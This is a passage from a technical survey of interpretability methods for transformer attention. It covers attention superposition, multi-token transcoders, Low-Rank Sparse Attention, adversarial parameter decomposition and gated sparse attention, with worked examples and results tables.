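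*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes another case, a two-head model that receives two signal tokens, each a number from 1 to 4, and has to output a token that depends on the pair. The first head attends to 2 if it is present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The second head has the reverse order. When the tokens are 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3. It would have attended to a 2 if there were one, so it promotes only the answers for 3 with 1, 3 or 4. The second head attends to 4, which rules out a 1, and promotes the answers for 4 with 2, 3 or 4. The correct answer, for 3 with 4, is the only one that both heads promote.

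Examining either head alone would show it promoting two wrong answers along with the right one. But a single head with at least four dimensions can also solve the task, so a shortage of heads did not force the two heads to share the task.

### Looking for superposition in language models

Researchers have several reasons to suspect attention superposition in real models. Attention-output SAEs reveal features that several heads write jointly. *Llamascopium*, a software library from Fudan University's OpenMOSS interpretability group, lists a February 2024 finding of superposition "in the wild" in a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Work that decomposes the weights instead of the activations provides separate evidence.

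Two heads writing in the same direction isn't enough to show superposition, because what each head does may be clear on its own. Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they suspected superposition but knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. They rule out the heads that jointly work out when to break a line, because each of those heads makes sense alone. A convincing example would be a job that looks obscure in every single head and becomes clear only when we view a few heads together. It could also be a job hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when it is strongly active.

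By this standard, the experiments below are indirect evidence of superposition. They show that units spread over several heads describe a layer more compactly. We would expect this under superposition, but it can also have other causes.

### Multi-token transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues extended the transcoder from one position to several. Their multi-token transcoder has three steps:

1. An encoder reads the residual stream at every position $j$ and computes feature activations $a_f^{(j)}$, as an SAE does.
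2. Each feature has a fixed list of mixing weights $c_{fh}$, one per head of the original layer. These combine the heads' attention patterns into a pattern for that feature, and this pattern moves its activation to later positions.
3. A decoder turns the moved activation into a vector at the receiving position.

If $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 for a token's own position and 0 elsewhere, the output at position $i$ is

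$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_{j \le i} \Big( c_{f0}\,\delta_{ij} + \sum_h c_{fh} A^h_{ij} \Big)\, a_f^{(j)}$$

Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 at an earlier token. Two heads attend to that token with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the feature's mixing weights for those heads are 0.7 and 0.5. The feature reaches the later token with a strength of 5 × (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 3.1. The $\delta_{ij}$ term lets a feature stay at its own token, so the same network can also imitate an MLP if researchers train it on the residual stream after the whole layer.

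The team calls the mixing weights a head loading vector. These weights are the same on every prompt, unlike the head loadings in an attribution graph. The method takes the attention patterns $A^h$ from the original model, so it can't explain how they form.

Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had readable patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s, or the first place where repetitive code breaks its pattern. Another tracked negative sentiment that was about to be reversed, and its output changed sign at the reversal. Induction features relied mainly on the known induction heads. Features of another common type attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. The team could not explain this pattern but compared it to edge detection in images.

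### One head per feature

To test for superposition, the team trained a version in which each feature could use only its most important head. At the same reconstruction error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse to a human reader and more often connected tokens with no obvious relation.

Jermyn and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence for superposition. The ratio is about what we would expect if a typical job used two to four heads, because the restricted version would need a separate feature for each head. But redundancy would produce the same ratio. If three heads all did nothing except induction, an unrestricted feature could cover all three and a restricted one could not, even though none of the heads would be doing more than one job. An unrestricted feature can also subtract one head's pattern from another's, which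 makes it more flexible whether or not the model uses that difference.

The team also tested whether it helps to learn jointly where information moves and what information moves. They trained one encoder purely as an SAE and then used a single-head transcoder to move its features. This did no better than joint learning, except when very few features were active and errors were large, and the features were much harder to interpret. A job's attention pattern and its content therefore seem best learned together, at least for these methods.

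### Units that span layers

A single job may also be spread across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the heads' value vectors in layers 4 and 10 of the same model, the layers with the clearest induction heads. One SAE covered layer 4, another covered layer 10, and a third covered both. At equal error, the joint SAE used about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined.

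Half is also the most that two layers can save by sharing features, since at that point nearly every active feature serves both. However, much of what a head reads in layer 4 is still in the residual stream in layer 10, so some of the saving may come from both layers reading the same information, even if they use it for different jobs. The result is good evidence that describing one layer at a time is wasteful, but weaker evidence that single attention jobs span layers.

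### Why the wide replacement layer stalled

The most direct approach is to train a new attention layer with many more heads than the original and make each head simple enough to do only one job. Unlike a multi-token transcoder, this layer computes its own attention patterns, so researchers could use it to explain both where information moves and what information moves. Anthropic mentioned early work on this approach in January 2024, and Jermyn and colleagues described the results in April 2025.

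They needed a penalty that would separate unrelated jobs without breaking up a job that is naturally complex. They settled on

$$\big(\|W_{QK}\|_* \,\|W_{OV}\|_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

where $\|W\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Take $\beta = 0.75$ and suppose every singular value is 1. A head that combines two unrelated rules has a sum of 2 in each circuit and costs $4^{0.75} \approx 2.8$, while two separate heads cost 1 each, so training favors the split. Now take an induction head that matches ten kinds of token and can copy ten kinds of content. It costs $100^{0.75} \approx 32$. Covering every combination with heads of rank 1 would take a hundred of them at a cost of 100, so training favors keeping the head whole. With $\beta$ below ½ the first split would not pay, and with $\beta$ above 1 the second would.

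The penalty had the right properties in theory, and Jermyn and colleagues found replacement heads for specific rules and for induction. But the results were always messy. Large numbers of heads were hard to train efficiently, there were many possible loss functions and settings, and the team had no single metric for comparing versions. They blame the training rather than the idea and think the approach could probably still work. They turned to simpler experiments that each addressed one part of the problem.

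### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

The same month, a method from OpenMOSS made a wide replacement layer practical by restricting it in a different way. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call it Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. It reads the input of an attention layer and learns to predict the output. Each unit $u$ reads one direction $w_v^u$ from the stream and writes one direction $w_o^u$ to it:

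$$z_i^u = \sum_{j \le i} A^{g(u)}_{ij}\,\big(w_v^u \cdot x_j\big), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^u\, w_o^u$$

At each position, only the $K$ units with the largest activations $z_i^u$ contribute to the output. The units in each group $g(u)$ share one set of query and key weights, and therefore one attention pattern $A^{g(u)}$.

Sharing query and key weights among units keeps the parameter count manageable. He and colleagues found that errors rose sharply when the query and key vectors had fewer dimensions than in the original heads, so the shared weights have full rank. Giving each unit its own full-rank weights would take about 613 million parameters for one layer of Pythia-160M, nearly four times as many as the whole model has. Sharing reduces this to 18 million.

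| For each layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Separate sets of query-key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Units sharing each set | 64 | 128 |
| Units active at each token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original and Lorsa | 2.25 million and 18 million | 64 million and 512 million |

Both models have 500 to 1,000 times as many units as original heads, but only eight times as many attention patterns. He and colleagues acknowledge that a group of units with the same query-key weights is almost an ordinary head with a sparsity rule added to its output. Most units never become active, as happens in attention-output SAEs.

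The units include narrower versions of several known heads. One in Pythia-160M does induction only for "you". When the current token is a word such as "thank" or "with", the unit attends to an earlier "you" that came right after the same word. Others increase a number by one, suppress a repeated name or attend to the start of the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, some units attend back to words on one topic, such as the presidency, from every later token in a sentence. In a 2026 conference abstract, He and colleagues also report units that do induction on characters within a token.

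To compare the units with features from attention-output SAEs of the same size, He and colleagues had GPT-4o write a description of each one and then predict its activity from that description. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6, the SAEs in 3, and the other 15 showed no clear difference. So splitting up the attention computation produced units about as readable as those from splitting up its output. Scores for both methods fell in later layers.

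### How 36 and 62 reach the end of a sum

Given "36+62=", Llama-3.1-8B has to bring both numbers to the last position before it can add them. He and colleagues found six units that do this, three for each number:

| First number | Second number |
|---|---|
| Between 27 and 43 | Ends in 2 |
| Last digit is 4, 5 or 6 | Between 55 and 99 |
| Last digit is 6, 7 or 8 | Between 38 and 63 |

Only 36 fits all three conditions on the left, because the last digit has to be 6 and no other number between 27 and 43 ends in 6. On the right, only 62 ends in 2 and lies between 55 and 63. The units together determine the number, though no single unit moves the number itself.

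An attention pattern would show only that the model attended to both numbers. The team found these units by testing which ones influence the answer. The units show in readable terms what information the model moved, but not how later layers turn the six pieces into 98. The labels also depend on the operation. The unit for second numbers that end in 2 responds in subtraction when the smaller number ends in 2, and in multiplication when the second number is 2 or 12.

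### How many heads share a unit

He and colleagues also estimated how much each original head contributes to each Lorsa unit, by expressing the output of one in terms of the outputs of the other, and counted how many heads it takes to account for 90% of a unit. According to the paper's main text, about 25% of units are spread over several heads. The detailed results in the appendix give a higher share, about half. There, about half the units come mainly from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three.

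Either figure would make sharing common, but neither shows whether heads are in superposition. The "you" unit comes almost equally from two heads in layer 5, but both are recognizable induction heads, so the job they share isn't hidden in either one. The estimate also relies on output directions, which overlap between heads. And the contributions are averages over more than a million tokens, so a unit that comes from one head in some texts and another head in others would count as shared, even if the two heads never contributed to it together.

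### What the units leave out

Lorsa leaves more of the attention output unexplained than an SAE does. This is expected because an SAE receives the vector it reconstructs, while Lorsa must predict that vector from the layer's input. Both methods tend to fail on the same tokens, which suggests that some of what they miss is hard for any sparse dictionary to capture.

The paper reports how the error depends on where the query and key weights start:

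| Query and key weights | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|
| Random at first, then trained | 11.3% |
| Copied from the original layer, then trained | 11.2% |
| Copied from the original layer and kept fixed | 12.4% |

He and colleagues conclude from the last row that Lorsa learns something the original weights don't contain. That conclusion needs some care, because the original layer produces its output from exactly those weights, with no error, as long as it can use all of its OV dimensions. New query-key weights can help only because Lorsa allows so few units to be active. They may help by separating jobs that the original heads mix, which is the method's purpose, or by producing a similar output through a mechanism the model doesn't use.

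The first two rows make the choice harder because random weights and copied weights lead to almost the same error. A low error therefore doesn't show that the learned attention is the model's own. We could trust the learned attention patterns more if both runs ended with the same ones. OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, the current guide to the software, strongly recommends starting from the original weights. That may keep the replacement closer to the model, but training can still move it away.

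### Complete replacement models

The replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues substitutes sparse units only for the MLPs. Lorsa makes this possible for attention layers too. Zhengfu He and colleagues first tried this on a two-layer transformer and recovered the induction circuit, although the model was too weak to show much else. In February 2026, OpenMOSS introduced complete replacement models, which combine transcoders and Lorsa in larger models.

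In April 2026, Lin and colleagues announced public graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts them, lists about 16,000 Lorsa units per layer, with 64 active at a time. Some units are very narrow. One in layer 27 is labeled "say 'lp'", for two letters that the model is about to output.

Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* also builds QK attribution into the graph by listing the query features and key features that contributed most to a unit's attention, separately and in pairs. On a prompt like the World War II question, the graph can show which features drew attention to option B, if its units do what the original heads do. The list explains the attention of a Lorsa unit, which has its own learned query and key weights, so a label that is correct for the unit may still be wrong about the heads it replaced.

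### Copying in many pieces

Attention-output SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all give each unit a single output direction. Luger and colleagues point out that if a job involves moving many kinds of information, this splits it among separate units. An induction head can copy almost any token, but a unit with one output direction can copy only one thing. In Pythia-160M, Lorsa has separate induction units for "you", "ve", last names, abbreviations and Italian text, among others. A graph for one prompt would contain the unit for that prompt's word but would not show that the same rule works for thousands of words.

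Grouping units might restore the rule. In the multi-token transcoders, induction features often had nearly identical mixing weights, so they moved different information with the same attention pattern. Jermyn and colleagues expected many small groups for narrow rules and a few large ones for copying. Instead, group sizes followed a smooth power law, with no gap between small and large, and the SAE trained on two layers gave the same result. There may be no natural size for an attention job. The data don't show where one job ends and the next begins, so a researcher who groups units has to decide.

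In Lorsa, the obvious way to group units is by shared query and key weights. Units in the same group are often related, but He and colleagues found that some groups have no common theme.

### Why a unit attends where it does

A single output direction makes the OV side of a unit easy to read, but the QK side is no simpler than in an ordinary head. Each set of weights in Lorsa still compares 64 or 128 dimensions, so the score for one pair of tokens can contain thousands of feature pairs.

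He et al. wanted to use query-key weights of rank 1, but doing so reduced accuracy. They suggest that some jobs may need many dimensions, such as induction, which has to match the previous token whatever it is. QK diagonalization ran into similar trouble with rank-1 matches. Luger et al. also doubt that sums of rank-1 heads can approximate every real head. They think most attention units might manage with a rank of 2 to 6, which researchers have some experience in interpreting, but some may need nearly all of a head's dimensions. They give the answer-selection head as a possible example, because it seems to have one general job but responds to many different features. Finding such a unit would not be enough to explain it, because nobody has a good way to describe it.

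Sharing query-key weights can also make a unit look more selective than its attention is. Lorsa's displays show how much each earlier token contributes to a unit, which is the attention weight times the value the unit reads there. Suppose a group attends equally to a name and a comma, with a weight of 0.5 each, and one of its units reads a value of 4 at the name and 0 at the comma. The display shows a contribution of 2 from the name and 0 from the comma. The unit attends equally to both tokens, but a reader could conclude from the display that it attends only to the name. The software guide's example settings for Qwen3-1.7B have 65,536 units and only 16 sets of query-key weights. Each set is shared by 4,096 units, which must therefore differ mostly in what they read and write.

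### The same output by a different route

A replacement can predict a layer's output well and still compute it differently. This risk is somewhat smaller for MLPs because a transcoder, like the layer it replaces, reads directions, applies a simple nonlinear function and writes directions. Luger and colleagues think this similarity can make transcoders faithful, though they call it an assumption that sometimes fails. Lorsa differs more from the layer it replaces, because it keeps only the strongest units after the attention step, which ordinary attention layers don't do.

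*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes between reconstruction and replacement as goals for MLPs, and the distinction applies equally well to attention. A good reconstruction matches the output of one layer, while a good replacement behaves like the original when substituted throughout the model and responds the same way to the same changes. Lorsa's figure of about 11% unexplained variance measures reconstruction. To test replacement, we could weaken "correct answer" features in the keys of both the Lorsa units and the original heads, and check whether attention and the answer change by the same amount in each.

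As an even more direct test, Luger and colleagues suggest applying all these methods to a few early-layer heads that people can already understand. They expect the right decomposition to give each of the line-width head's three jobs its own unit. If a method returned dozens of fragments, or units that combined two of the three jobs, we would have little reason to trust its units for less familiar heads.

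## Decomposing attention weights instead of activations

A replacement layer such as Lorsa is a new network with its own weights, so it can produce the right output through a different computation from the original layer's. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's existing weight matrices into parts. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) propose that the parts should add up to the original weights, that the model should need only a few of them on any input, and that each should be as simple as possible.

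*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied a later version of the method to a toy model that had learned induction and had two attention layers with one head each. The decomposition recovered the two expected steps. The query and key matrices and the first layer's value matrix each needed only one part. The second layer's value matrix used 11 parts, about five at a time. Christensen and Smith think the head needs several because it has to be able to copy any of 128 tokens and keep them distinct.

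They also point out that counting active parts can mislead, because removing all of a head's query and key parts doesn't switch the head off. Every score becomes zero, so the softmax spreads attention evenly and the head still moves an average of the earlier tokens.

### Parts that must survive any removal

In May 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and their collaborators extended the approach to a whole language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as

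$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a rank-1 subcomponent, which multiplies $u_c$ by the dot product of $v_c$ and the input. The matrix $\Delta$ is the difference between the original weight matrix and the sum of the subcomponents, and training keeps it small. There can be more subcomponents than dimensions, and they don't have to be perpendicular, unlike the directions in an SVD.

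Countless sums of this kind give the same matrix. To choose among them, VPD trains a second network that estimates each subcomponent's causal importance $g_c$ at every token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). It then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

and compares the masked model's predictions with the original ones. A necessary subcomponent always has a mask of 1. An unimportant one can have any mask from 0 to 1, depending on $r_c$, and the predictions should stay the same. Training draws some values of $r_c$ at random and gets others from an optimizer that searches for the most damaging combination. Two penalties keep the importances low and discourage subcomponents that matter on very many tokens, since these may combine unrelated jobs.

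VPD requires that any combination of unimportant subcomponents can be removed without changing the output, which is much stricter than requiring that all of them can be removed at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so the simpler test would discard them. But removing only one shifts the logit by 5, so VPD has to count both as important.

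The strict test also discourages subcomponents that are too narrow. If three subcomponents each did the same whole job on different texts, the output would be correct with only the right one switched on, but three times too large with all three on. Bushnaq and colleagues found that transcoders used more features as their dictionaries grew, whereas VPD used almost the same number of subcomponents when given eight times the capacity.

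The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads, and uses rotary position encoding. VPD split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were live, meaning they mattered at least occasionally, and an average token needed 205.

### Query and key subcomponents in pairs

VPD treats the query weights of all the heads in a layer as one matrix. A query subcomponent therefore reads a single direction $v_{Q,c}$ for the whole layer, but what it writes splits into a block $u^h_{Q,c}$ for each head $h$. Key subcomponents work the same way. Multiplying the two sums gives the attention score, here without $\Delta$ and the usual scaling:

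$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c}\sum_{k} \big(x_i^\top v_{Q,c}\big)\,\Big[\big(u^h_{Q,c}\big)^\top R_{i-j}\, u^h_{K,k}\Big]\,\big(v_{K,k}^\top x_j\big)$$

The outer factors measure how strongly the two positions activate the two subcomponents. The bracket is the pair's interaction strength, which depends on the head and, through the rotation $R_{i-j}$, on the distance between the tokens.

Suppose the query position activates its subcomponent with strength 2 and the key position activates the other with strength 3. The same pair could then have quite different effects in two heads:

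| | Strength at distance 1 | Added to score | Strength at distance 20 | Added to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.5 | 3.0 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Head B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

In head A, the pair favors the previous token. In head B, it favors a token much further back.

Bushnaq and colleagues plotted the interaction strength of every pair in one layer, by head and distance. The strength changes greatly with distance for some pairs and hardly at all for others. The plot needs almost no data, because it uses text only to find the usual sign of each subcomponent's activation. The weights don't determine that sign, since flipping the signs of both $u$ and $v$ leaves the subcomponent unchanged.

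They studied layer 1, the second of the model's four layers. It has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, which make 720 pairs, fewer than the active feature pairs behind a single score in GPT-2 Small. It also has 226 live value subcomponents and 97 live output subcomponents. Layer 1 is by far the sparsest layer, with 848 live subcomponents including those in its MLP, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in each of the others. The closest study of attention with this method therefore covers the layer that was probably easiest to interpret.

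### The previous-token pair

Head 1 of this layer looks like a standard previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Several other heads in the layer also attend to that token, but less strongly.

Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 explain most of this. The first matters on 96.7% of tokens and the second on 99.8%, so the pair doesn't distinguish between words. Their interaction varies with distance instead. In most of the heads, it is strongly positive for the last few tokens and weak or negative further back.

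When Bushnaq and colleagues removed query subcomponent 316 from the model, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended there strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference to the average. Subcomponent 316 also interacts with other keys, so to test the pair alone, they subtracted only the pair's contribution from the attention scores. This also eliminated the attention to recent tokens. The two results are strong evidence that a single pair produces previous-token attention in several heads at once.

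A model may use several heads to attend to the previous token because each head can read at most 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so several heads could carry more information about that token than one. To test this, the researchers compared the directions that the heads' OV circuits read, giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary more. The overlap was about the same as for random matrices, or slightly less. This is consistent with the heads dividing up the information, but the effects were weak.

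### Boundaries, "it is" and "there is"

Query subcomponent 316 also pairs with key subcomponent 119, which is active on punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". The key subcomponent matters on 16% of tokens. Their interaction generally peaks at longer distances than that of the previous-token pair, and the range differs between heads. Head 4 can attend to a boundary many tokens back, while heads 0 and 5 attend only a few tokens back.

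One query subcomponent thus has two functions, depending on the keys. The label "looks at the previous token" would leave out the second function. Information about the last boundary could help the model close a bracket or continue a list, for example.

A third behavior depends on the words at both positions. Query subcomponent 308 responds to linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remain". It interacts with two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and one that responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The interactions are strongest in head 3, weaker in head 5 and negligible in the other heads.

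This case shows why activation and importance need separate measures. In "she is", the verb activates the query subcomponent strongly, but neither key subcomponent has a match, so removing the query subcomponent usually makes no difference. The query subcomponent becomes important when the text contains "it is" or "there is".

In the "it" pair, a linking verb attends to an earlier "it", whether or not the two belong together. This rule is more accurate than the one the examples above suggest, that the pairs detect constructions like "it is likely that" and "there is a problem", where "it" and "there" don't refer to anything. The "it" pair also responds to "it is mine", where "it" does refer to something, and even connects a verb late in a text to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues discovered this by looking at how much the pair added to the score across whole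 prompts. A list of the tokens that activate each subcomponent would not have revealed it.

### Does this show attention superposition?

The previous-token pair spans several heads, and those heads also attend to boundaries. This is attention superposition in the loose sense that one function is spread over heads that also have other functions. Bushnaq and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a layer that spreads its computations over a smaller number of heads, and they don't claim to have shown that.

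The result also doesn't meet the standard set by Luger and colleagues, who want a behavior that is hard to recognize in any individual head. A plot of head 1's average attention pattern would show that it attends to the previous token. The decomposition also shows that the other heads do so through the same pair, but it wasn't needed to discover the behavior.

It is also unsurprising that the subcomponents span heads, because VPD decomposes all the heads' query weights together and favors using few subcomponents. If six heads read the same direction, VPD favors one shared subcomponent over six separate ones, whether the heads are in superposition or merely redundant. The weights of every query and key subcomponent in layer 1 are spread over more than one head, but the researchers call this weak evidence of shared computation. VPD can also find more local computations, such as those of the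 pairs for "it is" and "there is", which are mostly in one head.

A better candidate for superposition would be a pair that adds too little to any one head's scores to stand out in that head's attention pattern, but changes the model's prediction when we remove it from all the heads together. VPD lets us search for such pairs by their weights.

### Why a pruned circuit can look too simple

Bushnaq and colleagues also used subcomponents as the nodes of attribution graphs. In "The princess lost her crown", the model predicts "her" after "lost" with probability 0.586. Hundreds of subcomponents matter somewhere in such a prompt, so they looked for the smallest set that still predicts "her".

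They pruned the graph in two ways. The simple way removes everything outside the graph at once and checks the answer. It left six subcomponents. The adversarial way also requires the answer to survive random and deliberately damaging combinations of removals, and it left 150. The researchers then tested both graphs with each kind of mask:

| What happens outside the graph | Probability of "her", 150 subcomponents | Probability of "her", 6 subcomponents |
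|---|---|---|
| Everything removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random masks | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Most damaging masks found | 0.443 | Below 0.0005 |

The graph of six predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does, probably because it leaves out whatever favors other continuations in the full model. If we had only the first row, the graph would seem an excellent explanation, because it is short and readable and gives "her" such a high probability.

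The small graph fails badly in the last row. Suppose its six subcomponents give "her" a lead of 3 over "a", and that elsewhere one subcomponent adds 5 to "a" while another subtracts 5. "Her" leads by 3 whether both are present or both are removed, but "a" leads by 2 if only the first is present. The small graph omits both because they cancel, even though the model's prediction depends on the second counteracting the first. Pruning with random masks didn't solve the problem, as the resulting graph had 14 subcomponents and also fell below 0.0005.

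The larger graph, with 150 subcomponents, is better but still incomplete. The most damaging masks lower the probability to 0.443, so some of what the graph leaves out affects the answer.

The six subcomponents describe part of the computation, including one attention step. Early MLP subcomponents respond to "princess", and a value subcomponent in layer 3 carries information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost". The key subcomponent involved is active on almost every token, so the head apparently attends to "princess" because it is the previous token, regardless of its meaning. Removing the output subcomponent that writes this information changes the model's top prediction to "his". This account covers both where the head attends and what information it carries, although 144 other subcomponents in the larger graph also contribute.

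A second example shows the danger for attention more directly. After an opening angle bracket and the text "u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547. The previous-token and boundary pairs in layer 1 help carry information about the bracket forward. That information then helps form a layer 2 query for an opening bracket, which is a case of Q-composition.

Removing the attention-output subcomponents of layer 1 at "v" cut the full model's probability to 0.015. In the pruned graph, with everything outside it removed, the same removal left it at about 1.000. A researcher relying on that test would conclude attention in layer 1 was irrelevant. Under adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result.

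Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects a large share of published work that finds circuits by removing everything else. Their evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model, so we don't know how common the problem is. The concern is still serious, because the usual test gives high scores to the kind of graph that failed here.

An unrestricted search for damaging removals could also make irrelevant subcomponents look necessary. Suppose there are 100 unused subcomponents, half of which each add 0.1 to a logit and half of which each subtract 0.1. Together they have no effect, but removing only the negative ones raises the logit by 5. For single prompts, the researchers limit the search to subcomponents that already matter somewhere in the prompt. They don't know how robust an explanation should be, so 150 is not a definitive count either.

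### How far to trust the subcomponents

The decomposition doesn't fully pass its own test, because masking some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents changes the model's predictions a great deal. The researchers gave the optimizer more steps to find damaging masks and measured the change in predictions with KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320.

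Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero also raises the model's prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The 205 subcomponents kept at an average token are a useful summary of the model at that token, but they leave out much of what it learned.

Repeated runs of the decomposition don't find the same subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in a run that started from different random values. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, where identical subcomponents would score 1 and untrained ones scored 0.01. The directions that subcomponents read were more alike, at 0.52. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, we should treat "query subcomponent 316" as one way of dividing up the weights, and check whether the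 previous-token result holds in another run.

Another weakness is that the graphs' edges rely on gradients, which can greatly underestimate the effect of a match when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. The pathways to "her" might rank differently if measured with a larger change. The graphs also show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another, but not how to calculate the second from the first.

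The attention study covers three behaviors in one layer. The bracket example connects two attention layers, but the researchers have not systematically studied how query and key subcomponents work together across layers.

### A challenge from larger models

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai reported in *Weights Read and Write Features* that VPD did poorly on larger models. They decomposed one matrix from each of three models, then gave a language model four texts on which a subcomponent was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For VPD subcomponents, the success rate was 37% in GPT-2 Small, 20% in Gemma-2-2B and 22% in Qwen-3-8B. Ignoring low importances didn't help in the two larger models.

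Their own method reached 68%, 62% and 57%. It trains an SAE and a weight decomposition together, so that each part of the weights switches on with one feature. It also learns from the output of the matrix it is splitting, whereas VPD learns from the model's final predictions, many layers later.

The comparison isn't decisive. Only the Qwen matrix came from an attention layer, and it was an output matrix, which has no effect on where that layer's heads attend. Bushnaq and colleagues also say that VPD needs careful tuning for each new model, and Cao and colleagues were tuning a method that competes with their own. Cao and colleagues' method doesn't require that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, so readable parts might still give an incomplete account of the computation. But the results show that VPD's success on a small model may not carry over to a large one without further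 work.

Cao and colleagues also applied their method to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small and examined the "Mary" task. In one induction head, they found a query part for names and a key part for tokens that follow names. Removing this pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern. Removing another pair, in a later head that steers the model away from the repeated name, greatly reduced attention to that name. These removals directly test query-key matches in the model's own weights. The parts are still rather coarse, since induction after "John" requires a match for "John", and "token after a name" doesn't specify which name.

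Other researchers are combining weights with feature-based methods. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) uses query and key units from the weights in a QK attribution, then tests the candidate pairs on individual prompts.

The compute VPD needs may limit it as much as readability does. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore decompose only what a model uses on chosen inputs, from a single prompt to a large task, and leave the rest in one catch-all component. They report reproducible circuits in small language models. For attention, this could mean decomposing only the weights that matter for a prompt like "Aunt Sally", without first decomposing the whole model.

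## Training models with sparser attention

The methods so far analyze a trained model as it is. Researchers have also tried changing the model so that there is less to explain, either by removing most of the connections that attention makes between tokens or by setting most of the model's weights to zero.

### Gates on attention

Ordinary attention never switches a connection off completely, because the softmax gives every available position a weight above zero. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a gate to every pair of positions in every head of an already trained model. The paper was first posted in December 2025, and the version cited here splits the edges of attribution graphs by blocking one head at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces the gates to SPARTAN, a model that learns how objects in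 a scene affect each other.

Each gate $G_{ij}$ is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed). The model draws it at random, with a probability that depends on the head's existing query and key:

$$P(G_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q_i \cdot k_j}}, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j$$

If three positions have dot products of 3, 1 and 0, their gates are open with probabilities of 0.95, 0.73 and 0.50. The softmax, again without the square root, gives them attention weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Subtracting 5 from all three products leaves the weights unchanged but lowers the probabilities to 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01. Terms of a QK attribution that shift every score equally therefore have no effect in ordinary attention, but here they help to open or close the gates.

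The gates act after the softmax, so the remaining weights no longer have to sum to one. A head with all its gates closed moves no information, so it doesn't need an attention sink. Attention to the first token stays high through the later layers of the original GPT-2, but is close to zero from layer 5 onwards in the gated version.

### The training objective

The expected number of open gates is the sum of their probabilities. Training minimizes this number, subject to a limit $\tau$ on the model's prediction loss $L$:

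$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{layers}} \mathbb{E}\big[|G|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad L \le \tau$$

The training objective adds $\lambda(L - \tau)$ to the number of open gates and adjusts $\lambda$ during training. $\lambda$ rises when the loss $L$ is above the limit $\tau$, which shifts training toward improving predictions, and falls when the loss is below the limit, which shifts training toward closing more gates. Draye and colleagues also found that training was more stable when they penalized differences from the original model's predictions.

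| Model | Original loss | Limit | Final loss | Open connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

In a text of 64 tokens, the length used for GPT-2, a head can connect 2,080 pairs of positions, so 0.22% is about five pairs. After the sparse training, perplexity was about 2% higher for GPT-2 and 5% higher for OLMo, although OLMo's benchmark scores stayed close to the original's. Draye and colleagues also trained dense and sparse versions of Llama 3.2 1B on longer texts. The two versions were about equally good at finding a fact hidden in a long text, with accuracies of 0.918 and 0.919.

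### Smaller circuits in GPT-2

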